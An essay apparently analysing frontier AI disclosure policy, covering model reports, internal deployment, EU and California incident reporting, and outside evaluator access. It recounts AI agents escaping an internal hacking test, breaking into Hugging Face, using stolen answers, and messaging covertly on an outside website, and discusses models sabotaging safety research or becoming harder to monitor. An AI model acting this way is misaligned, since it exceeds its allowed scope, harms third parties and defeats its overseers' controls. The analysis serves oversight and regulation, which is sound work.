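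Suppose a model answers 80 of 200 questions correctly, gets 60 wrong and refuses 60. It scores 40 per cent if refusals count as failures, 57 per cent if the testers leave them out, and 70 per cent if they count as successes. Whether it passes a threshold of 55 per cent depends on the scoring rule. If the developer reports the three counts, a reviewer can calculate all three scores and doesn't need to accept the developer's rule.

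Some judgments cannot be made from raw numbers alone. The same system card reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment (its tendency to behave as its developer intends) as the main safeguard. Scientists can measure how much harder monitoring has become, but they cannot determine from that alone how much loss of monitoring is acceptable. Martino Lena's third example is a corporate decision. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and a few days later it committed to having outside evaluators work within the company.

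Martino Lena wants the next revision of the Code to include her taxonomy, as a list of the points in a model's life where developers make such choices. The AI Office would maintain the list, which could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would record each decision and their reasons under the relevant point. Officials could then see which positions most companies take and ask those that differ to explain why.

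All three of her examples come from public documents, so a careful reader could already have found them. A list would mainly help officials know where to look in every report. Its entries would have to be specific, because a developer could answer "Explain your approach to evaluation" with a stock paragraph but would find it hard to answer "How did you score refusals?" without revealing something about its methods.

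The decision to stop testing would be a good early entry, because when to stop is partly a scientific question. If a developer reports the score after each week of elicitation, a reviewer can see whether it had levelled off. If it was still rising, the developer should have to explain why it stopped, including whether the release date was the reason. STREAM already covers part of this by requiring reports to disclose how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant.

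### Models used inside the company

A test report for a released model may also contain little information about the risks of using the model inside the company. An employee's copy may have fewer safeguards, more computing power and access to the company's own code. A model that helps to build its successor could also corrupt the training data, plant weaknesses in the code or distort safety research, even with no criminal involved.

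California requires regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and the EU's Code requires Model Reports to describe how the developer uses the model in its own work. Neither specifies the details. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes fifteen questions for developers to answer. The questions also cover publicly available models if the company uses them for sensitive work such as AI research, safety testing or producing training data.

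| Category | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal model relates to public ones; its scores on a few tests of AI research and coding; the share of internal computing it uses; where its abilities differ from those of public models |
| Use | Its tasks; how long it works without human direction; the share of changes to the training system that a human expert reviews, and how |
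| Safeguards | Which safeguards are in place; how the company has tried to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment and for how easy the model is to monitor |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for employees; which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; how it reviews its practices; who has access |

The questions about use would probably help a reviewer most. If a model works for days without direction and changes the training system with little human review, a mistake could spread far before anyone noticed. A list of safeguards is more informative if the developer has tried to defeat them. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. He found several new vulnerabilities that a written description of the system might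 not have revealed.

Publishing some of the answers could do harm. For example, competitors might infer from a sudden shift of computing power to internal work that a company has a new model, and speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only summaries, delaying some facts, and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. To limit the work, developers would report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Developers already disclose some of this information when it suits them. Anthropic, for instance, has reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model.

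The test scores may quickly become less useful. The paper acknowledges that the most capable models may be approaching the maximum scores on two benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. Once they do, a large improvement in the model will hardly change its score. The reviewer would then learn more from how the company uses the model, such as whether engineers have stopped checking its work.

A developer that has answered all fifteen questions on a fixed list may also feel entitled to leave out other facts, even the most alarming one. Like other templates, the list therefore needs an open section, and the AI Office should revise it as companies find new uses for their models. Even so, the list would be a big improvement for a regulator that currently has to guess what to ask. The proposal's main weakness is that nobody has yet tested whether answers to these questions change what regulators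 decide.

### How the Scientific Panel gets information and raises an alert

The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 members in June 2026 for renewable 24-month terms. Most work at universities, according to the Commission, and all have signed a declaration of confidentiality. The declaration should make it easier for the AI Office to show them non-public material, such as a Model Report. Without such material, they depend on public documents, their own research and the Commission's willingness to ask developers for more.

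According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to the requests for information that the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes. This is a sensible use of scientific reviewers, because they can identify what is missing from an argument and the Commission can demand it.

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or that the model meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground lets the panel flag a powerful model that has escaped the strictest rules, for example because its developer underestimated the computing power used to train it.

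Members can decide at any time to prepare an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 7 Performance of tasks and preparation of documents*. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a vote by a simple majority of the members, at least 31 of the 60, to send one. The alert must name a contact at the developer and explain the facts and reasons behind it. It can include information the panel has gathered on its own initiative, according to the text of Article 90 reprinted by the German data-protection firm DATUREX. A worrying result in a public system card could therefore support an alert.

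After an alert, the AI Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may then use any of its formal powers, from requesting information to restricting the model. *Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations". However, Article 90 lets the Commission decide whether to act, so an alert only puts pressure on it.

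Vague reports make alerts harder to write because the panel needs facts to show that a risk is concrete, and "below our threshold for concern" provides almost none. A developer that reports a borderline score in full is therefore easier to challenge than one that replaces the same score with a single vague sentence. To avoid rewarding vagueness, the panel should treat a missing decision rule or elicitation record as a reason to ask the Commission for more information, well before it has enough evidence for an alert.

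No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November does not mention one. At that meeting, members were still working out the scope of their first projects, on evaluations, cyber risks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But alerts go to the AI Office through a secure channel, so the panel could have sent one without the public knowing.

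## Use in research partnerships

Some information about a model would do harm if a developer published it, and is more useful to specialist researchers than to a regulator. One example is a set of prompts that gets past the model's safeguards. Criminals could copy the prompts from a system card, and AI Office officials may have no time to study them. A few university researchers who specialise in such attacks could work out why the safeguards fail and how to repair them, and a small group is less likely to leak the prompts.

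Access to a model can be valuable for the same reason. Users often cannot see all of a model's intermediate reasoning, so outside researchers who want to know whether that reasoning would reveal a dangerous plan need the developer's help. The developer may benefit too, if the researchers have skills its own staff lack.

### Who should receive what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme for sharing information about the most advanced models. It sorts the information into three categories and names the recipients of each.

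| Category | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data and methods; computing power; current and planned training runs; how people use the model | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous abilities | Government, participating developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse; monitoring; security standards; occasions when procedures failed | Government, participating developers and independent experts |

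The scheme lets companies learn from each other's failures without revealing how they build their models. If someone used a model to write malware, the incident report would describe the misuse but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Another developer could then check its own model for the same weakness.

In a reciprocal scheme, developers receive information only if they contribute their own. This gives companies a reason to join and stops them from using others' findings while keeping their own secret. The incentive is weaker for a market leader, which may already know most of what its competitors could tell it. The scheme would need a minimum contribution, or a company could join by sharing very little.

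The independent experts come from universities and civil society. They receive the safety information and advise governments on what to ask developers for. Kolt and colleagues want experts who can keep secrets secure, know a relevant field such as virology, and have a "security mindset", meaning they are good at spotting how a system could fail or be abused.

A government body needs four capacities to be a suitable recipient:

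- **information security**, to protect what it receives;
- **technical competence**, to understand it;
- **governance capacity**, meaning the resources and legal authority to act on it;
- **independence**, meaning incentives to respond systematically and impartially.

Few bodies are strong in all four. The AI Office can order a developer to reduce a risk, but it has few staff to evaluate models. The US and UK institutes that specialise in testing models depend on developers' cooperation. Kolt and colleagues suggest that governments could divide the work, for example by sending reports about hacking to a cybersecurity agency.

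The scheme's main weakness is that it decides who receives information more by commercial sensitivity than by danger. In the paper's examples from biology, only governments receive the list of biological data used in training. But competitors and outside experts, as well as governments, receive the results of tests on whether the model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen, which could do far more harm than the list if they leaked in detail. Kolt and colleagues recognise that recipients might misuse information, and suggest that developers could share information about dangerous abilities with only some government bodies. The same caution should apply to companies and experts. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which may help to explain the scheme's emphasis on protecting trade secrets.

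A duty to share test results could also discourage developers from testing thoroughly. Kolt and colleagues propose to protect companies from liability that arises from what they report, and to punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. The protection would have to exclude liability for the harm itself, because otherwise a developer could avoid a lawsuit by reporting the harm first.

### Agreements with the US and UK institutes

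The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since August 2024 and that CAISI has renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

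By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on still unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI model versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other government agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

US officials can therefore learn things that no system card would contain, but outside researchers may learn little from the work. NIST's announcement does not cover what the evaluators may publish. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot judge whether it includes the right tests.

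The UK's arrangement with Google DeepMind leaves more room for publication. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), signed by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), promises the UK AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models. The two sides will also share information on signs of faster AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. The memorandum runs for 36 months, but it is voluntary and not legally binding.

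Google DeepMind (2025) says that, under a research agreement announced at the same time, it will share proprietary models, data and ideas with UK AISI and publish joint reports. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* includes among the first topics how to monitor a model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out) and how AI affects economic activity. Monitoring suits a partnership particularly well because it requires material that the developer holds and methods that other developers could use.

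Joint publication works well for findings that both partners are happy to publish, but poorly for a result that embarrasses one of them. The memorandum does not specify whether the institute could publish such a result alone.

Voluntary access can also disappear at short notice. Anthropic gave the institute no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. According to a Telegraph story relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, but dropped the request by October 2026. The request may have influenced Anthropic's decision, although neither the Telegraph story nor Martino Lena's account of the decision makes that connection. A British research programme that relies on voluntary access from American companies therefore also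 depends on the US government's willingness to allow it.

### Outside experts in the EU

The AI Office depends less on developers' goodwill, because it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and the developer must give them access. Confidentiality rules limit what those experts may publish.

The harder problem is finding people who know enough about advanced models and have no stake in the result. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office held about the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need. According to the Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office has also invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work within the company. Anthropic has committed to allowing such evaluations.

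Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, according to Martino Lena, who cites the news site Rapporteur. A permanent team could see a test result on the day it appeared and ask the engineers about it, whereas a developer need not submit a Model Report until the model goes on the market. The team could also study models that the company never releases. Its findings would be most useful if it could choose what to examine and report to the AI Office without the company's approval.

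With two people at each of fifteen companies, such teams would take 30 staff, about three-quarters of the AI safety unit. People who spend years at one company may also come to share its outlook, so the AI Office would need to rotate them. It could start with short visits to a few companies when written reports are least informative, such as just after a serious incident.

### A legal right to data under the Digital Services Act

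The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers data that is already public, such as posts on a social network. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which might include how a platform profiles its users.

To obtain non-public data, researchers must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, and study systemic risks in the EU or the measures companies take against them. They must keep the data secure, request no more than they need, and commit to publishing their results free of charge, according to the European Commission (2025). A national regulator, usually Ireland's because most of the large platforms are based there, decides whether they qualify. It must weigh the platform's concerns about confidentiality and security,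 and can end access if the researchers no longer meet the conditions, according to the legal analysis website Mondaq.

The results so far are poor. The system opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had yet obtained data, a Commission official said in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, summarised in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

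DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) is one team's account of its rejected request for TikTok data. The team's members had published on Article 40 and knew the law well. After about 80 working days, they learned that they had failed on five of seven points. Among other things, they had not shown clearly enough that they were independent of commercial interests or could keep the data confidential.

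Researchers also have to request data without knowing what a company holds. The DSA requires platforms to provide catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers would face the same problem with AI developers, since they cannot ask for the logs of an internal test they have never heard of. A good catalogue would list the kinds of tests, incident records and usage data a developer keeps, without revealing their contents.

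The right has some force. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. In July 2026, it accepted X's plan to correct the failures, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). A developer that declines to renew a voluntary partnership faces no comparable penalty.

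The DSA's strictest rules already applied to services run by some AI developers, including Google and Meta. In August 2026, the Commission also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers may therefore be able to apply for OpenAI's data on, for example, how ChatGPT affects what people read before an election. But the DSA covers risks that the service poses in the EU, so it is unlikely to give researchers access to an unreleased model or the records of its safety tests.

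| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | Terms | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements (CAISI) | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Agreements with five developers; testing may be classified | Not covered in the announcement |
| UK and Google DeepMind | Priority access to models; shared data and ideas | Voluntary, for 36 months | Joint reports |
| AI Office evaluations | Up to everything the developer's employees can access | Compulsory, with fines for refusal | Limited by confidentiality rules |
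| DSA, Article 40(4) | Non-public data from very large platforms and search engines | A regulator vets each application | Required, free of charge |

It is too early to call the DSA's system a failure. The Commission official said it was improving as regulators published guidance and researchers helped one another. But its delays would do more damage in AI, because a developer may have replaced a model by the time a regulator has spent four months on an application. The DSA also requires a separate application for each platform. A similar law for AI should vet researchers once and then let them make several requests, with a quick check that each is proportionate.

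### What developers may withhold

Article 78 of the AI Act, which sets out officials' duty of confidentiality, mainly restricts the people who receive information. It does not entitle a developer to withhold a document from the AI Office just because the document contains a trade secret, but it makes it harder for the AI Office to share that document with a researcher who has no official role.

Under EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An unusual training method fits this definition well. A bad test score fits it less well, because competitors could not copy anything from it, and the company's main fear is that customers would learn something about the product.

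Under California's SB 53, developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as those concerns allow. Developers must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Whether a developer is justified in withholding information depends on who would receive it as well as what it is. The questions in a test about biological weapons could help an attacker, so a developer has good reason not to publish them, but a virologist judging whether the test is hard enough needs to see at least some of them. The test score and its margin of error would rarely help an attacker or a competitor, so even the public should usually have them. Some information is also sensitive only for a time.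 For example, the date of a planned release is no longer useful to competitors after the release.

A careless redaction can remove everything that a reader needs:

> [Redacted] scored [redacted] on our virology test, which is below our threshold for concern.

An invented developer with the same secrets to protect could write:

> The release version, with its safeguards removed, scored 41 per cent on 150 questions about growing [name of virus removed: public safety]. Virologists averaged 63 per cent. Before testing, we set our threshold for concern at 55 per cent. We have removed four pages of sample questions [public safety] and one paragraph on training methods [trade secret]. Two virologists chosen by a government institute read the full report and found nothing in the removed passages that weakens our conclusion.

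The second version still lets a reader compare the model with experts and see how far it was from the threshold. She knows what kind of information is missing, how much is missing, and that someone outside the company has read it. She has to trust the two virologists, and a developer could still redact an embarrassing paragraph by calling it a trade secret. A regulator can discourage this by comparing a few redacted passages with the originals, which California's rule requires developers to keep.

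Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from incident reports before other companies and experts see them. This protects the developer's reputation while letting others learn from the mistake. It may not work well if only five to fifteen companies make advanced models, since readers could often guess the name from the kind of test or product involved. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and would give governments the name in any case.

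### Whether partners can stay independent

A researcher whose next project depends on a developer's permission has a reason to avoid offending it. She may choose a safer topic, soften a conclusion, or give the company more time to respond than she otherwise would. Kolt and colleagues call their outside experts "independent", but they list independence as a quality only for government bodies, and the qualities they list for the experts do not include freedom from conflicts of interest.

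Governments can have conflicts of interest too. The memorandum that promises the UK institute access to Google DeepMind's models also gives British scientists priority access to the company's scientific tools and discusses a version of its Gemini model for government departments. It states that taking part will not help or harm the company in competitions for government contracts. But ministers who want the other benefits might still prefer the institute to avoid a public dispute with the company.

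A developer that controls what outside researchers publish can distort the evidence even if every researcher is honest. Suppose outside teams test 100 models and find serious faults in 40. Developers approve all 60 clean reports for publication, but only 20 of the 40 critical ones. Readers see 80 accurate reports and conclude that 25% of models have serious faults, when the true figure is 40%. If each team announced its test before starting, readers would know that 20 reports were missing and could guess that developers had withheld them because they were critical.

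Developers sometimes invite outsiders who then find real problems, as Anthropic did when it let David Rein attack its monitoring system. But a company that expects to look bad can invite no one, and its absence from the published research would be easy to overlook.

Who selects and pays the outsiders probably matters more than their good intentions, as the misleading pollution audits in Gujarat suggest. US developers have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Unless someone other than the developers chooses the auditors or checks their work, these audits could also be misleading.

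A partnership agreement can protect researchers without placing much burden on the developer. It can guarantee access for a fixed period, so that the developer cannot end the project over a critical paper. It can also give the developer 30 days to request the removal of trade secrets or dangerous details, with an outside body to settle disputes, but no power to block the conclusions. The researchers should publish these terms with their results, because readers should give a favourable paper less weight if the developer could have stopped it.

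Many of the people who best understand advanced models have worked for a developer or hope to. Independence rules strict enough to exclude all of them would leave some tests to people who might miss a serious fault. Most projects would do better to disclose past employment, exclude anyone with a current financial interest, and have a second team without ties to the company repeat the most important tests.

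## Use in rule-making

Unlike a reviewer, who reads a Model Report to judge one model, a legislator or official who writes rules has to decide what every developer must do, usually for years ahead. That decision requires facts that no report on a single model can contain.

### What rule-makers need to know

Suppose a legislator is considering a rule that developers must test a model for at least a month before releasing it. One company's statement that it tested for three weeks doesn't help her much. If ten companies report their testing times in the same form, and eight already test for longer than a month, she knows that the rule would mainly affect the other two.

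A rule-maker also needs facts about models that the rules don't yet cover. Developers must submit Model Reports to the EU's AI Office only for models with systemic risk. These reports can show that the EU's computing threshold covers harmless models, but they cannot show that it misses dangerous ones. California has the same problem with its threshold of 10^26 operations. *California SB 53* (2025) encourages developers to report incidents with models below that threshold but does not require it.

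To see a trend, rule-makers need both the number of incidents and a total to compare it with, such as the number of tests run. If developers reported 10 escapes from test environments in 1,000 tests last year and 30 in 10,000 tests this year, the number of escapes tripled but the rate fell from 10 to 3 per 1,000 tests. Reports of near misses also help, because near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses before anyone gets hurt.

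The hardest thing to find out is what a rule costs and achieves. Neither the Code of Practice nor SB 53 requires developers to record how many hours they spend on their reports, and a company cannot know what would have happened without the rule. Comparing states with different rules can help. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states that the laws in California, New York and Illinois all define a reportable incident in the same words. New York's deadline is only a fifth as long as California's. Once both laws are in force, officials could compare the two reports on the same incident to see how much the extra time improves accuracy, unless developers send both states the same early version.

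### The case for disclosure first

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which academics wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, argues that a state should use disclosure to build the evidence for later rules. It starts from the observation that the industry has not settled on norms for transparency, and that there are large gaps in public knowledge of how developers acquire data, secure their models and test them before release, and of how the models affect people afterwards.

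Acting on little knowledge is risky because early choices are hard to undo. The report cites the early internet as an example of how the first decisions about a technology can shape it for decades. It therefore recommends policies that generate evidence, including requirements to publish information, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and ways to verify companies' claims.

The report recommends a system for reporting harm after release because even perfect safety rules would not prevent every serious accident. Existing agencies might be able to address some of the problems revealed by these harm reports without new AI laws. Where agencies lack the power to act, the harm reports would show legislators which gap to fill. The report also recommends that governments revise the thresholds that determine which companies a law covers, and replace computing power as the measure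 if it turns out to be a poor guide to risk.

This argument is strongest when disclosure places little burden on developers and the alternative rule would be hard to repeal. It is weaker if legislators could easily repeal the rule, since they could learn from trying it.

The main objection is that a government can keep asking for evidence instead of acting. California's history gives this some support. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and called for rules based on empirical analysis. He then commissioned the experts' report, and a year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that lets developers set their own standards. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with escaped models, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the order revived parts of SB 1047, including a "kill switch" for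 dangerous models.

California took two years to return to an idea it had rejected. It now has better evidence for the idea, and nobody can know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the escapes. The experts' report does little to justify delay. It took no position on any particular bill, and it counted predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, so a legislature that followed it would not have to wait for people to be harmed.

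A disclosure law is less likely to become an excuse for delaying stricter rules if it sets a date for the next decision and describes the findings that would justify them. SB 53 partly meets the first condition. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the three definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. These do not include the definition of a reportable incident. The department can only recommend changes, but according to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation.

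### How regulators heard about the Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible and had escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, by mid-September at the latest, but that report is not public, so outsiders know little about what it contained.

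OpenAI did not report every incident of this kind. In May, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, independent security researchers revealed this in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the researchers' claim and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

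Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly, since the Hugging Face hack seems to be the worst of its known cases. That is plausible, but three publicised incidents are weak evidence of a company's policy. OpenAI may have reported others that were never made public, and it may have been right about RubyGems. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Act required the missing report, while Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be.

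*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The uncertainty matters most for models that a developer has not released. The Act's exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems.

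There are good arguments for a duty to report such escapes. Under Recital 115 of the EU AI Act, a developer should report a serious incident caused by the "development or use of the model", and an internal test is part of development. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that the Act is product legislation built on ideas such as "placing on the market", and that experts disagree on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

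According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model that OpenAI had not released. A future escape might involve only models that are unavailable outside the company. A developer that read the exemption broadly could then conclude that it had no obligations to the AI Office. If the victim never noticed the break-in, officials would have no reason to ask about it.

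### What the Californian definition leaves out

California said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

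- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

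For this purpose, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

The hack injured nobody and the known damage was limited, so it could only have been an incident of deception. Arnold and Llerena find each criterion for such an incident uncertain. The agents got past restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which may have been deceptive. But they may just have used every available means to finish the task, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether they tried to hide what they did. The test was probably not "designed to elicit" the behaviour, because OpenAI meant to measure hacking skills inside a closed environment. The requirement of higher catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited losses is much less serious than mass injury.

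A developer would have to investigate an incident in depth to answer these questions, and the answers determine whether it has to report the incident to the state. Arnold and Llerena point out that this order is backwards, because a report is meant to provide the facts for such a judgment.

A definition based on harm can also hide a growing problem. Suppose models escape from tests 50 times in a year, and each escape has a 1 in 50 chance of injuring someone. If developers report only injuries, the state can expect one report that year, but there is a 36 per cent chance that it will receive none. Legislators could easily take the lack of reports to mean that escapes do not happen. If escapes double to 100 the next year, there is still a 39 per cent chance that the number of reports will stay level or fall. If developers had to report every escape, the state would receive 50 reports in the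 first year and 100 in the second.

Because New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, the same incidents could be missing from all three states' records. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that California's SB 53 inspired the other two laws. New York and Illinois copied the definition before California had much experience with it, and there was little experience to draw on elsewhere. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reports mandatory for general-purpose AI. Researchers had proposed many reporting systems with different and sometimes conflicting aims, but nobody had comprehensively studied which designs suit which circumstances.

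Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on what can be learned from an incident. Developers would report events that were unexpected, that showed advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that revealed a failure of safety or security. These reports could be short, and the state could reserve narrow definitions for more burdensome demands. They would also let an agency adjust the list, because events that are surprising now may be routine within a year.

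A duty to report "unexpected" events is hard to enforce, however, because a developer can always claim that it expected what happened. A duty to report whenever a model acts outside the environment its developer assigned to it would be easier to enforce. It would cover the Hugging Face hack without requiring proof of deception, intent or catastrophic risk. It would also cover many trivial events, such as an agent opening a public web page that the test did not allow. Developers could list those in a monthly log and send full reports only when a model entered someone else's system or got past a security control.

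A rule's wording can also affect how carefully a company looks for problems. If a developer has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and no law sets a minimum standard for that assessment, it can avoid reporting problems by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend minimum requirements for assessments. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some of their reports, so that the companies that look hardest for problems are not put at a disadvantage.

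The EU faces similar questions about wording. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, but the draft does not cover the separate duty for general-purpose models. The Commission published a reporting template for developers of those models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. It has also made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. This should make developers a little more willing to report doubtful cases, though it does not tell them which cases count.

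Critics of the draft guidance say it assumes that one system fails once and directly causes one harm. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* warns that several systems can interact and cause damage that builds up over many small events. A definition could miss a case like the German-language website, where each message may have been harmless, but a rule-maker would want to know that OpenAI's agents had found a way to communicate on someone else's site.

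### California's annual reports

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

If the office applies the same reading of the law to its annual report, the first report will leave out the Hugging Face hack, the year's best-known incident, and legislators could receive an incomplete official summary. The office could reduce the problem by stating what the definition excludes and listing publicly known incidents that fell outside it.

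The report will also depend on what the office asks developers. The reporting form must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description of it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The table compares these items with some questions Arnold and Llerena would ask about the Hugging Face hack.

| What a legislator might want to know | Does SB 53 require the form to ask? |
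|---|---|
| When did the incident happen? | Yes |
| Did it involve internal use of the model? | Yes |
| What happened? | Yes, in a "short and plain statement" |
| How hard was it for the model to escape? | No |
| Which safeguards had the developer removed? | No |
| How long did the developer take to notice and stop it? | No |
| Had anything similar happened before? | No |

Aggregating incident reports cannot recover information that the reports never collected. If 20 incidents all went unnoticed for several days, legislators would have a good reason to require better monitoring, but they could not see the pattern if the brief descriptions left out the delay. The law's wording seems to allow the office to add questions to the form, so it could probably fix this without waiting for the Legislature.

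With so few developers, removing names may not hide which company is involved. A sentence about an agent that broke out of a hacking test and stole the answers from another company would identify OpenAI immediately. The office could instead publish numbers, such as how many incidents began during tests, how many the developers discovered themselves, and the typical delay before discovery. With only two or three incidents a year, even these figures could identify a company, so the office may have to combine several years or give legislators a confidential version.

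SB 53 allows the office and the attorney general to send individual incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to secrecy and security. The same provision covers reports from whistleblowers but does not mention developers' summaries of risks from internal use, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. These summaries may contain the earliest warning that unreleased models have become more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that keep such information inside one agency.

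The attorney general must also publish anonymised information about whistleblowers' reports each year from 2027. Legislators could compare the two documents. If employees described many serious events but developers had reported almost none, either the developers would be breaking the law or the definition would be too narrow. The attorney general could check a sample to find out which.

### Which rules have changed

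California provides the clearest case so far of disclosures influencing new rules. On 18 November 2026, the Governor published recommendations that would expand incident reporting, require verified plans for containing and shutting down dangerous models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also let the state cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The announcement cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

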